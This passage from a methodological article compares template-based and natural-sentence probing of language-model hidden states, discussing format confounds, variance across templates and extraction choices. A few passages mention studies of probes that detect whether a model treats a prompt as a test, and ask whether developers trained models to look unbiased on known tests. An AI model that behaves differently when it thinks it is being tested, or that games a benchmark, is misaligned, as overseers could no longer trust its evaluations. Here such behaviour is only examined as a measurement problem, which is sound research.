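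Sahoo and colleagues then used regression to remove whatever the dataset, the number of answer options and the response length could predict. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, with chance at 33.3%. They conclude that format explains the entire separation.

The regression can't support that conclusion, because each dataset corresponds to exactly one label. Removing the effect of the dataset essentially subtracts each dataset's mean, which is also the mean for that kind of reasoning. The three classes then have nearly the same mean, which leaves little for a linear probe to separate them by. Accuracy would have fallen in much the same way even if the model did represent the three kinds of reasoning differently. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that they may have removed genuine information. They leave the more informative test, removing only the number of options and the response length, for later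 work.

Their result for the number of options is also puzzling. They report that this number predicts the kind of reasoning with 33.3% accuracy. But only the abductive tasks have two options and all the others have four, so a classifier could identify every abductive task, guess between the other two kinds, and be right about 67% of the time.

The study shows that a perfect score is uninformative in this design, because the probe could be detecting reasoning, vocabulary or layout. The equivalent mistake with word pairs would be to put all the hypernym pairs into "A is a kind of B" and all the antonym pairs into "A is the opposite of B". Centring each template would then remove the difference between the relations along with the difference between the sentences.

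No later correction can repair such a design, but choosing the data differently can prevent the problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes probes that separate test prompts from ordinary requests almost perfectly by their format. Its remedy is to include both kinds of prompt in both formats, so the format no longer predicts the label. In a word-pair experiment, putting every pair into every template does the same.

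### The spread across templates

The final step is to report the score for each held-out template as well as the average. Suppose one probe scores between 0.68 and 0.72 in six templates, with a mean of 0.70. Another scores 0.85, 0.84, 0.86, 0.83, 0.41 and 0.41, which also averages 0.70. The standard deviation is 0.01 for the first and 0.22 for the second. The second probe does badly in two templates, and the researcher should find out what those two have in common.

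Psycholinguists have known about a version of this problem since 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised studies that treated a small sample of words as if it were the whole language. The templates in a study are a sample too. Testing more word pairs makes the score for one template more precise but doesn't show how much the score would change with another template.

Noël tested the effect of wording by pairing each of six ways of presenting a prompt as a test with each of six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, for 36 combinations. The task text was the same under every wording. The direction that separates tests from ordinary use barely changed when the wording stayed the same and the tasks varied (cosine 0.9995). The average cosine between directions from different wordings was only 0.37.

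The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and score was positive for 21 combinations of wordings and negative for 15. Changing only the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

To find out how many wordings a comparison of models needs, Noël used a measure of reliability from psychology. For $k$ wordings and $n$ groups of items, it is

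$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{models}}}{V_{\text{models}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{wordings}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{items}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

Here $V_{\text{models}}$ is the variance due to real differences between models. The other terms are the variance from the interaction of models with wordings, the interaction of models with items, and everything else. A value of 1 would mean the scores rank the models without error, and a common minimum is 0.80. With one wording and one group of items, the value was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, because they do not reduce the wording term, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541.

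Noël estimates that a reliable ranking would take about nine wordings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest. The main estimate rests on only four models, and the exact number should not be applied to word pairs. The wording in Noël's experiment also defines the concept, because the direction comes from the contrast between two wordings. In a word-pair experiment, the labels come from a dictionary and stay the same in every template, so the wording may well matter less.

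Technical choices that papers often don't report can matter as much as the wording. Noël implemented the same published method in 12 ways, varying details such as which layers were included and how the start marker was treated. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance in the scores, more than any other single factor. A researcher who compares templates has to keep these details fixed and report them.

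Averaging over very similar sentences adds little. In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote physics problems in four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail, such as the floor area of the laboratory. They trained a probe to predict whether that detail would affect the model's confidence in the correct answer. The probe reached an AUC of 0.760 using hidden states averaged over all four versions, and a separately tuned probe reached 0.747 using a single version. With 135 problems, a difference this small could be due to chance.

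### Cases where wording matters little

Some results persist when the wording changes. In *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), two commercial models rated 500 places on qualities such as the intelligence or morality of their inhabitants. If developers had trained the models to look unbiased on a known test, the bias in the ratings should have been weaker with the original wording than with the new ones, but it was not weaker in either model.

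But the new wordings did change how often one model, GPT-6 Luna, refused to answer. When the rating scale was reversed, its refusals to rate intelligence in one setting rose from 10% to 61%. The average of the remaining answers then covers a different set of places. The same can happen in a probing experiment if the researcher drops the pairs that don't fit a template, so the researcher should use the same pairs with every template.

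Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, interrupted Qwen3-8B while it was solving arithmetic puzzles and asked for an answer with three different prompts, including "Final answer:" and "My current best answer is". The hidden states of the answers had an average cosine of 0.95 across the three prompts. A shared offset alone could produce a cosine that high, but the accuracy of the full method also barely varied between prompts, ranging from 0.944 to 0.946.

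Probes for whether a sentence is grammatical also transfer to kinds of error that were not in their training data, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) shows. When probes were applied at the part of the sentence where the error becomes apparent, accuracy was on average 14.0% higher if the training and test errors were of the same kind than if they were of different kinds. At the end of the sentence, the advantage was only 6.6%. The advantage was largest in small and medium-sized models.

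Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 50 open models in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* and also found that larger models are less sensitive to wording. They masked different combinations of words in a question to measure how each combination affects the model's answer. Then they made small changes to the template, such as writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". In their examples, 60% to 80% of the strong effects changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half even when the answer stayed the same. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the model processes the words in the same way, so a probing experiment has to compare the probe's scores between templates directly.

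A poor held-out score can also come from the training template. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examines function vectors, which make a model perform a task, such as forming plurals, when a researcher adds them to its hidden states. For tasks that worked at all in the original template, moving a vector to another template lowered accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 on average. How well a vector worked in its own template strongly predicted how well it worked in others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 across six models. Most vectors that seemed not to transfer had therefore already failed in the original template.

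A researcher can check whether a result depends on the template by training a probe on each template separately and testing it on all the others. If the scores are put in a table with one row per training template and one column per test template, a poor training template lowers the scores across its row, while an unusual test template lowers them down its column.

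## Templates compared with natural sentences

A probe that works in several templates may still fail in ordinary text. Language models are trained mostly on ordinary text, so many researchers avoid templates and use natural contexts, which are corpus sentences that contain the word.

| | Templates | Natural sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the word | The same for every word | Different for every word, and related to its meaning |
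| Words covered | Any word, even a rare or invented one | Only words with enough sentences in the corpus |
| Sense of the word | Usually open | Usually clear |
| Resemblance to training text | Often low | High |
| Work involved | Writing one sentence or a few dozen | Searching a corpus and running the model many times per word |

Natural sentences have limited coverage even for common words. Schiekiera and colleagues wanted 50 sentences for every noun and took them from C4, a large collection of web text. They started with the 6,000 most frequent nouns in a lexicon and kept the 5,000 most frequent that had enough sentences. Lists of hypernym pairs contain much rarer words, and a natural sentence for a pair has to contain both of them. A template can be filled with "corkscrew, tool" as easily as with "dog, animal".

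### What an average over sentences represents

Hidden states from natural sentences also reflect the topics of those sentences. One way to limit this is to use only the hidden states at the tokens of the word under study. *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) did this for 68 words that children learn early, with up to 30 excerpts per word from a collection of child-language transcripts. To separate the word from the topic, it averaged the final hidden states over the word's tokens and then over the excerpts. This can only partly succeed, because attention has already mixed information from the surrounding words into those hidden states.

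The choice of sentences also determines which sense the average represents. If a share $p_s$ of the sentences uses word $w$ in sense $s$, and $m_s$ is the mean vector of those sentences, the average is

$$\bar h_w = \sum_s p_s\, m_s$$

If the vector for "bank" is averaged over natural sentences, with nine about savings banks for every one about river banks, the savings bank sense gets nine tenths of the weight. *Using Distributional Principles for the Semantic Study of Contextual Language Models* (2021) relies on this weighting, sampling sentences at random so that the average is close to the word's most common sense. That is the wrong sense if the word list pairs "bank" with "slope", since the pair refers to a river bank.

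Sampling sentences at random may not give the best word vectors. *Deriving Word Vectors from Contextualized Language Models using Topic-Aware Mention Selection* (2021) sorted sentences by topic and took the same number from each. These vectors performed substantially better than vectors from random sentences. Learning a separate weight for each topic didn't improve them further, so the benefit probably came from the greater variety of contexts.

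### One template against 50 sentences

The broadest comparison of the two approaches is *Where meaning lives* (Tikhomirova and Wulff, January 2026). They tested five encoders with 304 to 570 million parameters, including BERT and RoBERTa, and five decoders with 14 to 32 billion, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. They used probes to predict 58 features of words. Most of these features come from experiments in which people rated words for qualities such as concreteness, or recognised them as quickly as possible. The other 16 come from corpora and describe how frequent a word is or how varied its contexts are.

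Tikhomirova and Wulff extracted a vector for each word in three ways:

- from the word alone;
- from the word in the template "What is the meaning of the word ___?";
- from 50 random C4 sentences containing the word, by averaging its hidden states.

They started with 9,966 words, about half of them nouns, and drew random sets of 4,000. For each feature, model, layer and method, they trained a ridge regression and tested it on words outside its training set. Their main score was selectivity, which they calculated as the $R^2$ for the real labels minus the $R^2$ for shuffled labels.

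The $R^2$ for shuffled labels was always negative, between −0.58 and −0.01, because a regression fitted to noise predicts new words worse than a constant would. A method can therefore score higher on selectivity just by overfitting more to the shuffled labels.

That explains little of the result here. Compared with using the word alone, the two methods with context raised median selectivity by 0.112 and plain $R^2$ by 0.106. All 58 features improved. *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* (2021) likewise notes that vectors from isolated words do very poorly on standard word-vector tests.

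Some of the gain may come from the word's position rather than from meaning. In a decoder without a start marker, an isolated word is the first token of the input, with the drawbacks described earlier. But position can't explain all of the gain, because the encoders improved too, and they always have a special token in first position.

Averaging over 50 sentences consistently gave better results than the template. Even so, Tikhomirova and Wulff regard the loss as minimal and suggest the template for large studies. It saves computation, since 9,966 words require 9,966 model runs with one template and 498,300 with 50 sentences each.

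The extraction method also changed which layers seemed to represent meaning. Isolated words produced sharper and later peaks in selectivity. With context, selectivity stayed at 80% to 90% of its peak through large parts of the network. Results differed about as much between methods as between models, so a claim that concreteness peaks at a certain layer is incomplete unless it specifies the extraction method.

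The choice of score also affects which layers rank best. In encoders, 7% of the best layers were in the last fifth of the layers when Tikhomirova and Wulff ranked them by selectivity, but 30% were when they used plain $R^2$.

Other findings were more stable. Features such as frequency tended to peak in earlier layers than concreteness or pleasantness. With the 50-sentence average, the depths of the features correlated at more than 0.30 between any two models. No feature had its highest selectivity in the final layer of any model.

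### Separating averaging from naturalness

The comparison between the template and the corpus average changes two things at once:

| | One sentence per word | Average over 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Tested | Missing |
| Corpus sentences | Missing | Tested |

Averaging alone could explain why the corpus sentences did better. Averaging over 50 sentences reduces independent noise to about a seventh, whether the sentences come from a corpus or a researcher. This could be tested by averaging over 50 templates of different grammatical types. The benefit would come from averaging if the templates matched the corpus average, and from natural text if they did no better than a single template. Gjølbye and colleagues came close to this test by averaging over 96 sentences, but they didn't compare the result with corpus sentences.

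The answer may well lie in between, so it would help to test both kinds of sentence in sets of 1, 5, 10 and 50. Much larger sets are probably unnecessary. Tikhomirova and Wulff saw diminishing returns beyond 50 sentences in pilot tests, and *Obtaining Better Static Word Embeddings Using Contextual Embedding Models* reports that performance quickly levels off as the corpus grows.

Even if natural sentences did better in this comparison, the surrounding words could be the reason. For example, sad words often appear near "funeral". To measure this effect, a researcher can replace "funeral" in its 50 sentences, "picnic" in its 50, and so on with the same invented word, then train a probe on the resulting vectors. The probe's score measures how much information the surrounding words provide on their own.

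### Compounds alone, in a template and in real sentences

In an earlier study of BERT, the template's results fell between those of isolated words and natural sentences. The study, *A Psycholinguistic Analysis of BERT's Representations of Compounds* (Buijtelaar and Pezzelle, 2023), used 628 English compounds that people had rated for dominance and transparency. Dominance runs from 0, if the meaning depends entirely on the left part, to 10, if it depends entirely on the right. Transparency runs from 1 to 7 and measures how well people can infer the meaning from the parts. "Handgun" has a dominance of 8.13 and a transparency of 6.29, while "muskrat" has 7.53 and 2.80.

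They estimated both ratings from cosines, without training a probe. If $L$ is the cosine between the compound and its left part, and $R$ the cosine between the compound and its right part, the estimates are

$$\text{dominance} = 5(R - L) + 5, \qquad \text{transparency} = 3(L + R) + 1$$

These are the rank correlations with the human ratings, taken from the best layer of BERT-large, with the static vectors of GloVe for comparison:

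| Input | Dominance | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 0.247 | 0.195 |
| "This is a ___" | 0.491 | 0.308 |
| Average over Wikipedia sentences | 0.586 | 0.476 |
| GloVe | 0.541 | 0.304 |

The template achieved 72% of the improvement from natural sentences on dominance, but only 40% on transparency. Buijtelaar and Pezzelle conclude that part of BERT's difficulty with isolated words comes from the lack of any sentence, and the rest from the lack of meaningful context.

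However, the comparison put the template at a disadvantage. It set one template against an average of 89 sentences per word, so the effect of averaging can't be separated from the effect of using natural sentences. "This is a ___" fits "handgun" but not "sunlight", and it doesn't fit "cheap", the left part of "cheapskate". Buijtelaar and Pezzelle also don't mention centring, and a template adds the same offset to all three vectors, which distorts the cosines between them. A better template and centred vectors might have narrowed the gap.

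Natural sentences had limits too. At least one word occurred in only a single sentence, and one test used words that hardly ever appear in corpora. To find out whether BERT takes the order of a compound's parts into account, Buijtelaar and Pezzelle reversed the compounds, turning "wartime" into "timewar", and gave the reversed words to the smaller BERT without context. The correlation with the original dominance ratings fell from 0.39 to 0.11, so BERT's vectors do depend on the order. A template would also have worked for this test.

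Natural context also didn't remove the effect of tokenization. Compounds that the tokenizer splits into more pieces received higher transparency estimates. This may be because a split compound shares a token with one of its parts, as "snow" + "board" does with "snow".

### Ranking models by the words they predict

In *Comparing Template-based and Template-free Language Model Probing*, Shaier, Bennett and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two approaches rank models in the same order. They tested 16 general and biomedical encoders on four datasets with templates and six with natural sentences. Each item was a sentence with a gap, such as "Dante was born in [gap]". The model scored every candidate from a list, and the item counted as correct if the right answer scored highest.

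Two collections of facts, Google-RE and T-REx, were available in both forms. Average accuracy on Google-RE was 0.025 with templates and 0.094 with natural sentences. On T-REx it was 0.11 and 0.21.

The rankings often changed too. On Google-RE, the biomedical model Bioformer came 7th with natural sentences and 15th with templates, while RoBERTa-base moved from 12th to 7th. BERT-large was best both times. Changes lower in the rankings are less reliable, because some of these models got almost nothing right and a few lucky guesses could move them several places. With templates, Bioformer's accuracy was 0.00098, or about six correct answers out of 6,110.

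Natural sentences also contain clues that templates lack. For the singer Tan Jiexi, the template was only "Tan Jiexi (born [gap])". The natural sentence gave the day and month of birth before the gap and the city after it, so even a model that had no information about the singer could predict that a year was missing. Shaier and colleagues prefer natural sentences for estimating how much knowledge a model contains, because such tests give a lower bound on that knowledge and natural sentences gave a higher one. That reasoning works only if the extra text doesn't help the model guess.

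The templates were also harder for the models to predict. Shaier and colleagues measured this with pseudo-perplexity, which is calculated by hiding each token in turn and is higher when the model gives the hidden tokens lower probabilities. On Google-RE, BERT-large's pseudo-perplexity was 25.1 for templates and 6.8 for natural sentences. Unfamiliar wording may explain the difference, but names could also contribute, because they are hard to predict in any sentence and make up most of a template like "Peter F. Martin (born [gap])".

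These scores measure predicted words, not hidden states, and a template can affect the two differently. Models repeated the same answers more often with templates than with natural sentences, as expected if the fixed text shifted every prediction towards the same words. A probe trained on hidden states from one template can learn to correct for a constant shift, but the model's output layer can't because it isn't retrained for the template. Model rankings based on probes may therefore change less than those in this study, though its results are still a good reason to compare models in more than one way.

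### From isolated words to running text

A direct test of transfer is to learn a direction from words without context and apply it to words in ordinary sentences. Busigin and Pinter did this in June 2026 while studying how models put split words back together. They wanted to predict from an early layer whether the model would succeed with a particular split, such as "fo" + "lder".

They compared the fifth of the split words that the model reconstructed best with the fifth it reconstructed worst. The direction is the difference between the mean hidden states of these two groups, scaled to length 1:

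$$\hat d = \frac{\mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{successful}} - \mu_{\text{failed}} \rVert}$$

A word's score is the projection of the hidden state at its last piece onto $\hat d$. For the test in running text, Busigin and Pinter put the words into sentences from Wikipedia and measured again how well the model reconstructed them. These are the AUCs at layer 2 of Llama 2 7B, where 0.5 is chance:

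| Direction learned from | Tested on | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated words | Isolated words | 0.94 |
| Words in sentences | Words in sentences | 0.97 |
| Isolated words | Other words in sentences | 0.91 |

The direction from isolated words therefore worked almost as well in running text. The same was true in the other 11 models they tested, at an early layer chosen separately for each. Moving to sentences changed the AUC by at most 0.04.

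Transfer became worse in later layers, where the AUC fell below 0.7 in Pythia-6.9B, GPT-2 XL and OPT-6.7B but stayed above 0.8 in GPT-J-6B and Gemma-2-2B. Directions learned from words in sentences still worked in those layers, so the information was still there, but in a form that the isolated-word direction no longer matched. Busigin and Pinter explain that in early layers, little of the preceding text has reached the word's last piece. As more of it arrives, the hidden state looks less like the isolated word's.

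The decline in AUC means the sentences must have shifted some words' scores more than others. AUC depends only on how the words rank, so adding the same amount to every score would not change it. Subtracting a mean doesn't correct for these uneven shifts.

The study is about reconstructing words, not their meaning, and it used no templates. But it suggests that testing transfer only in early layers can mislead. A probe for word relations might transfer from templates to natural sentences at layer 2, where representations contain little context, but fail at layer 15.

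### Which to use

The choice depends on the question:

| Question | Main material | Check |
|---|---|---|
| What does the model represent about a word in general? | An average over varied templates | An average over corpus sentences, for words that have enough |
| What does it represent about one sense? | Natural sentences that use the word in that sense | The same sentences with another word in its place |
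| What does it represent about a relation? | Every pair in every template | Natural sentences that contain both words |
| Which model represents something better? | Both, with the same words | Whether the two rankings agree |

When used to measure a word's general meaning, templates treat rare and common words alike, and averaging over several templates reduces the influence of any single wording. If there is time for only one sentence per word, Tikhomirova and Wulff's results suggest that a single template is good enough for many features. For more frequent words, the corpus average is a useful second measurement. If the two measurements differ for a word, the researcher should check which senses and topics appear in its corpus sentences.

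To capture a particular sense of a word, the model needs a sentence that makes that sense clear. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) predicted how concrete people find a word in a given sentence. With BERT-base, the correlation was 0.82 when the model received the sentence and 0.71 when it received only the word. For 11 sensory and motor qualities, the average correlation was 0.67 with the sentence and 0.54 without it. Each test set had only about 90 sentences, but the advantage is plausible because an isolated word has the same vector whichever sense the rater had in mind.

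In a decoder, the text that makes a word's sense clear has to come before the word. "I put my savings in the bank" works, while "The bank looked after my savings" does not. Feng and colleagues confirmed this limit with five-word sentences. From the hidden state at the subject, a probe could tell whether the object was a living thing 87% of the time in BERT-base, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, in an unmodified Llama 2 7B.

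The layer the vectors come from also matters. Feng and colleagues also tested whether a probe could use the cosine between a word's vectors in two sentences to tell if the word has the same sense in both. With unmodified Llama models, the probe was right only 54% to 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The vectors came from the final layer, which was never the most selective in Tikhomirova and Wulff's study, so a middle layer might have done better.

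The main result for a relation between two words should come from templates, because natural sentences can reveal the relation through phrases like "such as". Bare pairs are easy to add as an extra condition, but their good results under fine-tuning may not carry over to a frozen model. To see whether the result holds in ordinary text, the researcher can apply the trained probe to corpus sentences that contain both words of a test pair. The random pairs in this test must also come from real sentences, such as "dog" and "table" from a sentence about a dog lying under a table. The researcher can also train a separate classifier on these sentences with both words removed, to measure how much the remaining text reveals about the relation.

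Researchers comparing models should use both templates and natural sentences and report the ranking from each. Combining the results into one score would hide a disagreement like the one over Bioformer. The best layer may differ between models and between extraction methods, so researchers should choose a layer for each combination of model and method, using words that don't appear in the final test.

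Training and testing the probe on both kinds of sentence, with new words in every test, combines the two approaches in one experiment:

| | Tested in templates | Tested in natural sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in templates | Does the probe work when the text is the same for every item? | Does the result carry over to ordinary text? |
| Trained in natural sentences | Does the probe still work without helpful surrounding text? | Can a probe find the property in ordinary text at all? |

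If a probe trained on templates fails on natural sentences but one trained on natural sentences succeeds, the model may represent the property differently in the two settings, or the second probe may be relying on the surrounding words. Testing the second probe on templates helps distinguish these explanations. If it succeeds, the surrounding words can't be the whole explanation. If it fails, both explanations remain possible, and the next step is to replace the words under study in the natural sentences and measure how much of the score remains.
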